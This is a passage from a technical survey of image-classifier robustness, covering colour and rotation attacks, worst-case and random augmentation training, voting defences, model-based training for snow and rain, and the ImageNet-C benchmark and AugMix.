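| Hue and saturation shifts | 88.9% | 93.1% | 99.4% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 93.4% | 99.5% | 59.2% |
| ColorFool without region rules | 94.8% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 60.8% |

The region rules lowered the attack's success rate by at most about three percentage points. On CIFAR-10, ColorFool succeeded against the same three designs at least 97.1% of the time. Its images also fooled other classifiers much more often than images from pixel attacks did, but mainly when they were made against a stronger network and tested on a weaker one. Images made to fool AlexNet changed ResNet50's label only 11.4% of the time.

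Bhattad and colleagues' attack, cAdv, turns a photograph black and white and gives it to a neural network trained to colour such pictures, along with hints about the true colours in some places. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), the attack then varies the hints and their locations until the recoloured picture fools the classifier. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) adds that cAdv groups the pixels by colour and alters the groups with relatively high entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Bhattad and colleagues attacked ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG19 on ten ImageNet classes, with full access to the models.

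*Natural Color Fool* replaces ColorFool's hand-written rules with a library of colours found in real scenes. It also refines the result using the gradient of a substitute model, whereas ColorFool relies only on random trials.

### Brightness and contrast on their own

None of these attacks isolates plain brightness or contrast, but there is a reason to expect them to do less harm than hue shifts or rotations. A convolutional filter adds up pixel values with fixed weights $w_j$, so its response to a brightened and stretched image is

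$$\sum_j w_j (c\,x_j + b) = c \sum_j w_j x_j + b \sum_j w_j$$

Apart from clipping, a brightness or contrast change multiplies a first-layer filter's whole feature map by one number and shifts it by another. This preserves the pattern in the map, and for edge-detecting filters the shift nearly vanishes because their weights add up to about zero. By contrast, a hue shift mixes the three colour channels, and a rotation turns a vertical edge into a slanted one that other filters detect. Later layers can still work poorly when responses are unusually strong or weak, so this argument makes robustness to mild brightness and contrast changes plausible but does not prove it.

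Indirect evidence shows that non-uniform changes in lightness can greatly reduce accuracy. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, so that only differences in lightness affect its predictions. Its accuracy was 88.3% on unaltered images and 4.1% under ReColorAdv. But the attack could lighten some colours while darkening others, which a brightness control can't do, so this result is only weak evidence about uniform changes.

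The CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough comparison of hue and rotation attacks. A single random rotation and shift made a residual network wrong 39% of the time, while a single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on about 14% of images. After a long search, accuracy fell to similarly low levels, 2.8% for rotation and shift and 5.7% for hue. The networks differ, and the hue attack can use the entire colour wheel and also change saturation, while the rotation stops at 30 degrees. The comparison therefore shows only that both attacks can greatly reduce accuracy at the ranges researchers usually test.

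Corruption benchmarks include changes in brightness and contrast, but at fixed strengths, so they measure average performance rather than the worst case. The worst case would be easy to measure, because it would require testing at most a few hundred versions of each photograph.

### Chaining several transformations

An attacker can also apply several changes in a row, and their order may matter. Suppose one step adds 0.3 to every pixel value and another halves the contrast by multiplying by 0.5. If two pixels start at 0.7 and 0.8, brightening first gives 1 and 1.1. Clipping reduces the 1.1 to 1, so halving leaves both pixels at 0.5. Halving first gives 0.35 and 0.4, and brightening then gives 0.65 and 0.7, so the pixels still differ.

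Without clipping, a search over $c$ and $b$ covers both orders, because either order gives some combination of those two numbers. Clipping makes the order a separate choice for the attacker. Five different transformations have 120 possible orders, and searching all of them takes 120 times as much computation as searching one, so an attacker with many transformations may need to optimise the order along with the settings.

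The order in which a colour change and a rotation are applied makes little difference. A linear colour change gives the same result before or after a rotation, apart from clipping and the filled-in corners, because the weights in bilinear interpolation add up to 1. *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) reports that different orders of colour and geometric changes led to similar results.

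Their attack writes the colour change as a matrix. With $p$ for a pixel's three colour values,

$$p' = A\,p + b$$

where $A$ has nine entries and $b$ has three. Brightness and contrast are special cases, but $A$ can also mix the colours. In the stronger versions, the program sorts pixels into 8 or 16 groups by colour and gives each group its own matrix. It then combines this with a small stretch, shear or shift of the whole picture and follows the gradient for both at once. (In the limit of one group per pixel, the colour part becomes an ordinary pixel attack.)

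On CIFAR-10, combining geometric and colour changes made the geometric change needed about 30 times smaller than in a purely geometric attack, and halved the colour change needed compared with colour alone. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the geometric change was about 14 times smaller, but the colour change was somewhat larger. Structural similarity, an automatic score that is 1 for identical images, was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 for the combined attack, 0.941 for colour alone and 0.637 for geometry alone. The last score is lower than the visible damage warrants, because structural similarity is very sensitive to any movement.

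The combined changes also transferred well. Chen and colleagues made 900 high-confidence attack images for one CIFAR-10 classifier and tested them on a second one newly trained on the same data. The second classifier got 29.4% of them right, compared with 70.8% for high-confidence L∞ pixel attacks. Adding randomly recoloured images to the training data raised accuracy only to 30.6%, while adding images found by a gradient attack on the colours raised it to 50.9%. The attack images were fixed in advance, so a new search against each retrained classifier would probably have lowered accuracy further. The original classifier was also weak, with 78% accuracy and no augmentation in its training.

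Laidlaw and Feizi ran a new search against each network, optimising all parts of the chain together. The TRADES network's accuracy was 59.2% under ReColorAdv, 53.6% under a pixel attack and 26.6% under stAdv, the attack by Xiao and colleagues that bends the image. It fell to 5.7% under all three at once. As with rotations and shifts, testing attacks separately can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

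### Whether the images look natural

Several of these attacks are claimed to make changes that people won't notice. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 paid participants. Before the main task, each person had to pass a colour blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Participants then rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from -2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six extra items checked whether they were paying attention.

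The study covered three colour attacks and three that use diffusion models. All six targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. Participants rated only images that the model misclassified after the attack.

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shifts | Colour | 14.2% | -1.06 | 0.92 |
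| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | -1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | -1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | -1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | -0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | -1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered images look like real ones. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that there is none. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two average ratings differ by more than a set tolerance, here 0.2 points, and the data didn't rule this out for any of the six attacks. A study with too few participants could get the same result even if the images were indistinguishable, but the gaps here were 1.1 to 2.7 points, more than five times the tolerance, so people could clearly tell the altered images from real ones.

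The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the easiest to spot. *Natural Color Fool* tended to spread strong colours over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches. The older hue and saturation attack mostly produced a greyish tint and looked more natural than either. This may be partly a selection effect, since the attack succeeded on only 14.2% of the photographs, perhaps the ones where a mild change was enough.

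That success rate is far below the 88.9% that Shamsabadi and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet50. Fazlija and colleagues used an adversarially trained network and photographs that it classified with high confidence, both of which make an attack harder. They acknowledge that an attack may need more conspicuous changes to fool a more robust network. The same attacks might be less noticeable against ordinary classifiers, where a search can stop at a smaller change. The participants had also just practised finding edits, so they were more suspicious than someone casually looking at photographs.

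The study didn't include ColorFool. Shamsabadi and colleagues judged its images with an automatic quality score. The images averaged 5.24, and the original ImageNet photographs averaged 5.23. This is weak support for their claim that the colours look natural, because automatic scores can differ from people's ratings. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures into one ranking, *Natural Color Fool* came first, although people had rated its images the least natural of all.

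The language model GPT-4o (since superseded) did better as a rough check. Shown one image at a time, it rated 89% to 95% of the images from each colour attack negatively and 96% of the real photographs positively. It flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images. Such a filter might therefore stop many heavy recolourings before they reach a classifier, but not subtler edits.

The study refutes the claim that people can't see these changes, at least for these six attacks as run against this network. The attacks don't reliably produce unrestricted adversarial examples as Fazlija and colleagues define them, because that definition requires an image to look unmodified. The result doesn't excuse the classifier's errors, though. Participants rated how edited each picture looked and didn't have to name what it showed, and an odd red tint doesn't change the correct label for a picture of a lizard.

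As with rotations, whether a colour change alters the correct label depends on the classes. None of CIFAR-10's ten classes depends on colour, but ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples, red wine and Arctic foxes, and a large enough hue shift could make the original label wrong. Neither Hosseini and Poovendran nor Shamsabadi and colleagues asked people to name the objects in the altered images, so some of the attacks counted as successes on ImageNet may have changed the correct label.

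## Random augmentation compared with training on the worst case

The obvious defence against rotated, shifted or brightened images is to train on such images. The defender then has to decide how hard to look for the harmful ones:

- **No search.** Random augmentation trains on whatever transformation it happens to draw.
- **A few random tries.** Worst-of-k training draws k transformations, runs the network on all of them, and trains on the one with the highest loss. It doesn't need gradients to choose the transformation.
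- **Full search.** The training program tries every point on a grid for every image at every step.

### How a few tries change what the network learns from

Take an image that the network misclassifies under 1% of the transformations in the attack space. Random augmentation trains on a harmful version in 1% of its visits to that image. Worst-of-10 training does so whenever at least one of the ten draws is harmful (assuming that harmful versions have the highest loss), which happens with probability

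$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly ten times as often. More generally, rank the transformations of an image by loss, and write $q$ for the share that have a lower loss than a given one. Worst-of-k training gives that transformation $k\,q^{k-1}$ times the weight that random augmentation gives it. With $k = 10$, the most harmful transformation counts ten times as much and the median one about a fiftieth as much. Raising $k$ therefore moves training gradually from the average-case loss towards the worst-case loss.

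Engstrom and colleagues estimate that worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training, because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) gives a factor of about five. Training with a full search over the 775-point grid would take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training, so Engstrom and colleagues use the full search only for testing.

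### Results for rotations and shifts

The table compares standard training, random augmentation and worst-of-10 training on the same attack space as before, with rotations of up to 30 degrees.

| Dataset and training | Clean | One random transformation | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
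| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, random augmentation closes most of the gap without any search. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way does as well on randomly transformed photographs as on unaltered ones, but its worst-case accuracy is still 32 points lower. Worst-of-10 training adds 10 points of worst-case accuracy but only 1.5 points of average-case accuracy, so testing on random transformations alone would make the search look like a waste of computation.

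A quick test can also overstate an augmented network's robustness. With ten random tries per image, the augmented CIFAR-10 network scored 79.9%, 21 points above its accuracy on the full grid.

Engstrom and colleagues write in their introduction that augmentation "only marginally increases robustness on CIFAR10 and ImageNet". That is right for ImageNet, where the gain was 1.5 points, but wrong for CIFAR-10, where their table shows a gain of 56 points that they later describe as a great improvement. The introduction's wording makes sense only if "robustness" means getting close to clean accuracy.

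Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with their own networks and the same grid. Averaged over five runs, they measured accuracies of 9.5% for standard training, 58.3% for random augmentation and 71.2% for worst-of-10. The corresponding accuracies were 18.9%, 82.6% and 90.4% on the SVHN house numbers, and 5.1%, 28.5% and 38.2% on the 100-class CIFAR-100. The ordering was the same on all three datasets, so it is well supported for small images.

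They also ran a finer grid of 7,500 points to check how much the 775-point grid misses. Accuracy for the worst-of-10 networks fell by another 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one on SVHN. The 775-point grid therefore overstates accuracy slightly, but not by enough to change the comparison.

Engstrom and colleagues trained on a wider range than the attacker may use, with rotations of up to 40 degrees. This raised their CIFAR-10 results slightly, to 61.7% with random augmentation and 71.2% with worst-of-10. On ImageNet, it lowered the worst-of-10 result from 52.8% to 50.2%.

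The robustness gained from augmentation also depends partly on how the training images fill the corners that rotation leaves empty. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotations with black corners scored 59.9% on a grid of transformations with black corners, but only 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled the corners. Training on both kinds of filling, over the same range of transformations, gave about 57% for black corners and 52.6% for mirrored ones.

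*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* reports that adversarial training improved worst-case accuracy under rotation but clearly lowered clean and average-case accuracy compared with augmentation. This loss of accuracy is the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a dataset of birds, which usually appear upright, adversarial training did barely better than rotation augmentation even in the worst case. *Training or Architecture?* (2021), which shares much of its text with that paper, adds that the differences are smaller on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs with no natural upright orientation. The benefit of searching for worst-case rotations probably depends on how strongly a dataset favours one orientation and on the method used to find hard examples.

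### Why ImageNet is different

On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and barely raised worst-case accuracy, while worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the explanation that follows is conjecture.

ImageNet may be harder to learn, and a network trained for the usual number of steps may not be able to learn every rotation of 1,000 classes as well. The CIFAR-100 results partly fit this explanation, since augmentation there gained 23 points, compared with 49 on CIFAR-10, and cost 3.6 points of clean accuracy. But a shortage of capacity can't explain why the worst-of-10 network, which had the same design and was trained on harder images, kept its clean accuracy.

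Under a grid of shifts alone, the standard network scored 60.4% and the worst-of-10 network 61.2%. The randomly augmented network scored 45.7%, almost the same as the 45.2% of a network trained without ImageNet's usual random cropping. Perhaps the random rotations and shifts replaced the usual cropping in random augmentation but were added to it in worst-of-10 training. If so, random augmentation should be compared with the network trained without cropping, which scored 16.5% on the full grid. Augmentation would then have doubled that accuracy, and much of the advantage of worst-of-10 would come from cropping.

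This explanation has two problems. Engstrom and colleagues call the random rotations and shifts "additional" augmentation, which suggests that the cropping stayed. The random shifts should also have taught the network something about position. Settling the question would require retraining the networks with identical cropping. Until then, the ImageNet figures are weak evidence that random augmentation fails on large photographs.

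The augmented ImageNet network was also less accurate on unaltered photographs (66.0%) than on randomly transformed ones (68.6%). Its training may have included too few upright, centred photographs.

### Voting over random transformations

A defender can also use random transformations after training. Engstrom and colleagues make several copies of each incoming image, randomly rotate each copy by up to 15 degrees and shift it by up to 5% of the image size, and output the label that the network gives most often. This leaves the network unchanged, but each prediction takes one forward pass per copy.

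Voting over random versions of the incoming image favors the label the network gives most often. With two labels and nine votes, the majority is right about 90% of the time if the network is right on 70% of the random versions, but only about 10% of the time if it is right on 30%. Voting therefore helps when the attacker has found a small region of errors, and lowers accuracy when errors are common around the image.

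| Network | Clean, single | Clean, vote | Grid, single | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 98.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 92.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
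| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Voting works best on networks already trained on rotations. It raised the augmented CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by 11 points and also raised its clean accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network lost 12 points of clean accuracy, because voting turns upright photographs into rotated ones, which that network classifies poorly. The augmented ImageNet network gained 6 points on unaltered photographs, which fits the guess that upright photographs were too rare in its training.

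Voting lowered the standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 18.8%, probably because the attacker's rotation and the voting step's rotation add up. If an attacker turns a digit by 30 degrees, the voting step works with angles of up to 45 degrees, where this network makes many more errors. Results from the other MNIST networks support this explanation. Those trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees lost a little accuracy from voting, while those trained on up to 40 degrees gained a little.

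Randomness in the vote may also help the attacker. If the program draws fresh votes for every query, an image that the vote classifies correctly 99.9% of the time at each of 775 grid points is classified correctly at all of them with probability $0.999^{775}$, or about 46%. Some of the measured errors may therefore come from unlucky votes that wouldn't recur if the attacker sent the same image again.

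### Penalising changed predictions

Yang and colleagues keep the transformed images but change the loss. They add a penalty for giving different outputs on two versions of the same image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{t \in T} D\big(f(t(x)),\, f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. One choice for $D$ is the squared distance between the two lists of scores. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

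$$D_{\text{KL}}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With the KL divergence, the formula is TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' defence against pixel changes, applied to rotations and shifts.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the upright image and 0.6 on the rotated one. Both predictions are right, but the penalty is about 0.31 because the probabilities differ. If both were 0.6, the penalty would be zero, and only the first term, the ordinary loss, would push them up.

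Some variants of the method compute the first term on the transformed image instead of the original. Replacing the maximum with a single random transformation turns the method into random augmentation with a penalty and no search for the worst case.

Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. They divide all possible images into separate sets, each containing the permitted versions of one picture, and show that a classifier with the lowest worst-case loss must give the same output throughout each set. If the true label depends only on which set an image belongs to, this classifier also has the lowest ordinary loss, so robustness needn't reduce clean accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data and a family of functions that includes every invariant one, so the result isn't guaranteed for a real network trained on 50,000 photographs.

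| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random augmentation + KL penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst-of-10 + KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Gradient search + KL penalty | 90.0% | 78.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% |

In the second row, random augmentation with a penalty did at least as well in the worst case as worst-of-10 training without one, and it used a fraction of the computation. The poor worst-case results of plain random augmentation therefore come partly from the lack of a search and partly from a loss that treats each transformed copy as a separate image and doesn't compare it with the original.

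Searching more random draws for the worst case brought diminishing returns. With the KL penalty on CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 73.4% with one draw, 77.3% with ten and 77.5% with twenty. Yang and colleagues report that going to twenty made training take about three times as long.

Training with five gradient steps per image gave the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, even though following the gradient is a poor way to attack with rotations. One of these networks kept 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the gradient attack, compared with 77.7% under grid search. A training method apparently doesn't need to find the worst transformation each time, as long as it keeps supplying fairly hard ones.

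Clean accuracy roughly matched the theory. On SVHN, where house numbers already appear at various angles, the penalised networks were more accurate on unaltered images than the standard network, which scored 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy was one to three percentage points below the standard network's 92.1%.

These comparisons are somewhat biased towards the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using grid accuracy on the test images. But the advantage held over a wide range of $\lambda$, so this bias probably doesn't explain gains of 6 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. *Squared $\ell_2$ Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) reported similar results on other image tasks, where a penalty improved on augmentation alone and a penalty combined with worst-case augmentation generally did best.

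Yang and colleagues also tested networks with some response to rotation built into their structure. One of them, G-ResNet44, handles turns of 90 degrees exactly, but this evidently does little for a turn of 17 degrees, since the network scored only 16.9% on the CIFAR-10 grid with standard training. With random rotations added, it reached 71.6%, slightly below an ordinary network with random augmentation and the KL penalty.

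### Learned models of snow, rain and light

Random and worst-case training both need a program that produces the transformations. Rotation has a formula, but there is no known formula for making a sunny street look snowy. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn such a program from examples. They collect one set of images without the change and another with it, such as traffic signs in clear weather and in snow. The two sets don't need to show the same signs or have labels.

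They then train MUNIT, an existing image-translation network, to split an image into its content and its conditions. Keeping the content and varying the conditions produces new versions of the same sign. The result is a function $G(x, \delta)$, where $x$ is an image and $\delta$ is a short list of numbers, usually two or eight, that controls how the snow or light looks. A defender can treat $\delta$ just like an angle, and Robey and colleagues propose three ways to choose it:

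- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws it at random.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws k values and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.

All three also train on the original image. The table shows some results for networks trained on labelled images of one kind and tested on images of the other, which only $G$ had been given (without labels).

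| Change from training to test | Standard | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low to high brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| German traffic signs, high brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Traffic signs, no snow to snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Traffic signs, no rain to rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

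The learned transformations helped a lot, but searching them for the worst case made little difference. MDA and MRT were within about two points of each other in every row, while MAT was much better in one row and much worse in two. In a separate test on house numbers, increasing MRT's draws from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2%, but more gradient steps made MAT worse.

One reason is that these are average-case results on a fixed set of test images. Searching for the worst rotations during training also added little to average-case accuracy. Robey and colleagues didn't search for the worst $\delta$ for each test image, where a difference should appear.

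MRT's search for hard cases may also have been weaker than its name implies. In the published pseudocode, the program draws a $\delta$ for every image in a batch, adds up the losses, repeats this k times, and keeps the round with the highest total. That round usually combines hard draws for some images with easy draws for others. If losses are independent and roughly normally distributed, the hardest of ten draws for a single image is about 1.5 standard deviations harder than average. Choosing the hardest of ten rounds for a batch of 64 makes each image only about 0.2 standard deviations harder on average, which is close to plain random augmentation.

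The method depends on the quality of $G$. When Robey and colleagues used a version of MUNIT that had trained for only ten steps and produced noise, the classifier did no better than a standard one. Its accuracy was higher with versions of MUNIT that had trained for longer.

### A comparison from 2026

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared these methods again on traffic signs. They trained a small two-layer convolutional network on 19,610 clear images of 14 kinds of sign, and tested it on snow and rain at five levels of severity, with 3,334 images per level. They ran each method five times. They also tried two hybrids, which start MAT's gradient search either from a random $\delta$ or from the worst of ten.

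Under the heaviest snow, MDA, MRT and MAT scored 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8%, while standard training and adversarial training in pixel space both fell below 70%. Under the heaviest rain, the three methods scored 59.2%, 59.5% and 62.8% with a $G$ trained on the same severity, compared with 57.9% for standard training. Training with milder rain worked better, giving 66.1% for MDA and 70.2% for MAT. Training on the most extreme version of a change therefore isn't always the best preparation for it, perhaps because very heavy rain hides too much of the sign. The hybrids needed more computation than MDA and brought no clear benefit over MAT.

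Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend MDA as the efficient compromise, arguing that it performs about as well as MAT. Their tests support this for snow, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 1.3 points in favour of MAT to 1.9 in favour of MDA. They don't support it for rain, where MAT's lead of 4.1 points was statistically significant, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.2. Whether that lead justifies MAT's ten gradient steps per image depends on the application.

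They also measured calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Under the heaviest snow, all the networks were far too confident. Their confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average for the model-based methods and by 30 or more for the others.

The comparison slightly favours the model-based methods, which had access to images of snow and rain through $G$, while standard training saw only clear images. Robey and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the standard network also trained on labelled images with mild snow. MRT still did better, by 1.5 points on moderate snow (88.0% against 86.5%) and by about 10 points on the heaviest snow. AugMix, which mixes several simple image changes, did worst in the 2026 study, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its usual consistency loss.

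A learned model may not be worth the extra effort for simple brightness and contrast changes. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that AugMix was at least as accurate as the model-based methods in earlier studies of these two changes, although MAT often had the best calibration.

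## Training on broad mixtures of augmentations

A defender who expects rotated images can train a classifier on rotations, but often nobody can predict how the images it receives will be changed. A lens may frost over, or a website may compress a photograph until it looks blocky. Some methods therefore train the network on many different changes, in the hope that it will also handle changes that were not in its training data.

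Training a network on one kind of distortion isn't enough to make it robust to others. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur didn't prepare it for other types, and fine-tuning on several types could slightly reduce its performance. The usual explanation is that the network memorises the particular distortions in its training images.

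### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard tests of resistance to unfamiliar changes. For ImageNet-C, they damaged the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, at five levels of severity each, which makes 75 versions of every photograph:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
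- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

They discourage training on these 15 corruptions, and supply four extra ones for tuning.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

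The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the network's error rate divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and multiplied by 100. A network that averages 40% errors on foggy photographs, where AlexNet averages 80%, scores 50 for fog. An mCE of 70 means that the network's error rates average 70% of AlexNet's, not that it gets 70% of the images wrong.

A second score, relative mCE, subtracts each network's error on clean images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted photographs only because it was much more accurate on clean ones. Corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

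ImageNet-P tests whether predictions stay stable under small changes. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, rotates or gets brighter. There are ten kinds of change. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x^{(i)}_j) \neq \hat y(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

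or the chance that the label changes from one frame to the next. (For noise, the comparison is with the first frame.) Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability and averaging over the ten changes gives the mean flip rate, mFR. When the object slowly changed size, a ResNet-18 switched labels between 15.6% of adjacent frames. With at least 30 steps per sequence, that is more than four switches on average for a single photograph.

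Both benchmarks measure average-case performance on fixed images, as Hendrycks and Dietterich stress. They don't include a search for the change that most harms a given network.

### From searched policies to random ones

The operations that these methods mix come from *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018). Until then, researchers had chosen augmentations by hand. AutoAugment searches for a good combination, called a policy, from 16 operations such as rotation, shearing, brightness and contrast.

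A policy in the search has five sub-policies, and the training program picks one of them at random for each image. Each sub-policy applies two operations in order, with a set probability and strength for each. One that the search found for house numbers shears the picture sideways with probability 0.9, at strength 7 out of 10, and then inverts the colours with probability 0.8. (A 3 is still a 3 in a photographic negative.) With ten possible strengths and eleven possible probabilities, the number of policies is

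$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

A controller network generates an augmentation policy, a small classifier is trained with it, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out images serves as the controller's reward. The search covered about 15,000 policies per dataset and took roughly 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. The reward was accuracy on clean images, so any gain in robustness was a by-product.

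Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) dropped the separate search in *RandAugment* after finding that the best strength increases with the size of the network and of the training set. A policy tuned on a small classifier and a few thousand images is therefore likely to be too weak for the real task. RandAugment has only two settings, the number of operations $N$ and their shared strength $M$. It draws the operations with equal probability from a list of 14, so $N = 2$ gives $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences. Trying a few values of $N$ and $M$ is enough to tune it. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.6% clean accuracy with either RandAugment or a policy from the computationally expensive search, compared with 76.3% for ordinary augmentation.

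### How AugMix works

Applying several operations in a row adds variety but can quickly ruin a picture. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead run several short chains side by side and blend the results with the original:

1. Build three chains. Each applies one, two or three randomly chosen operations to the original image, at random strengths.
2. Draw three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. At the default setting, all combinations are equally likely.
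3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using these weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution. At the default setting, all values are equally likely.
5. Blend the average with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Suppose that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and that $m = 0.4$. The original then makes up 0.4 of the final image, and the three chains make up $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ and $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. If a pixel has the value 0.8 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 1 in the three chains, its new value is

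$$0.4(0.8) + 0.3(0.2) + 0.18(0.6) + 0.12(1) = 0.608$$

AugMix rarely shows the network a plainly rotated image, because a blend of an upright truck with a rotated one looks like a double exposure. At the default settings, only about 1% of blends have less than a tenth of their weight on the original and more than four fifths of the rest on one chain ($0.1 \times 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.012$).

The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss. The program makes two blends of each training image and runs the network on all three versions. Write $p_0$ for the predicted probabilities on the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for those on the blends, and $M$ for the average of the three. The loss is

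$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

$$\text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(D_{\text{KL}}(p_0, M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_1, M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_2, M)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The loss compares only the prediction on the original image with the label. The blends affect training only through the second term, which is zero when all three predictions agree.

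Take a two-class problem in which the network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7. The first divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 0.116$$

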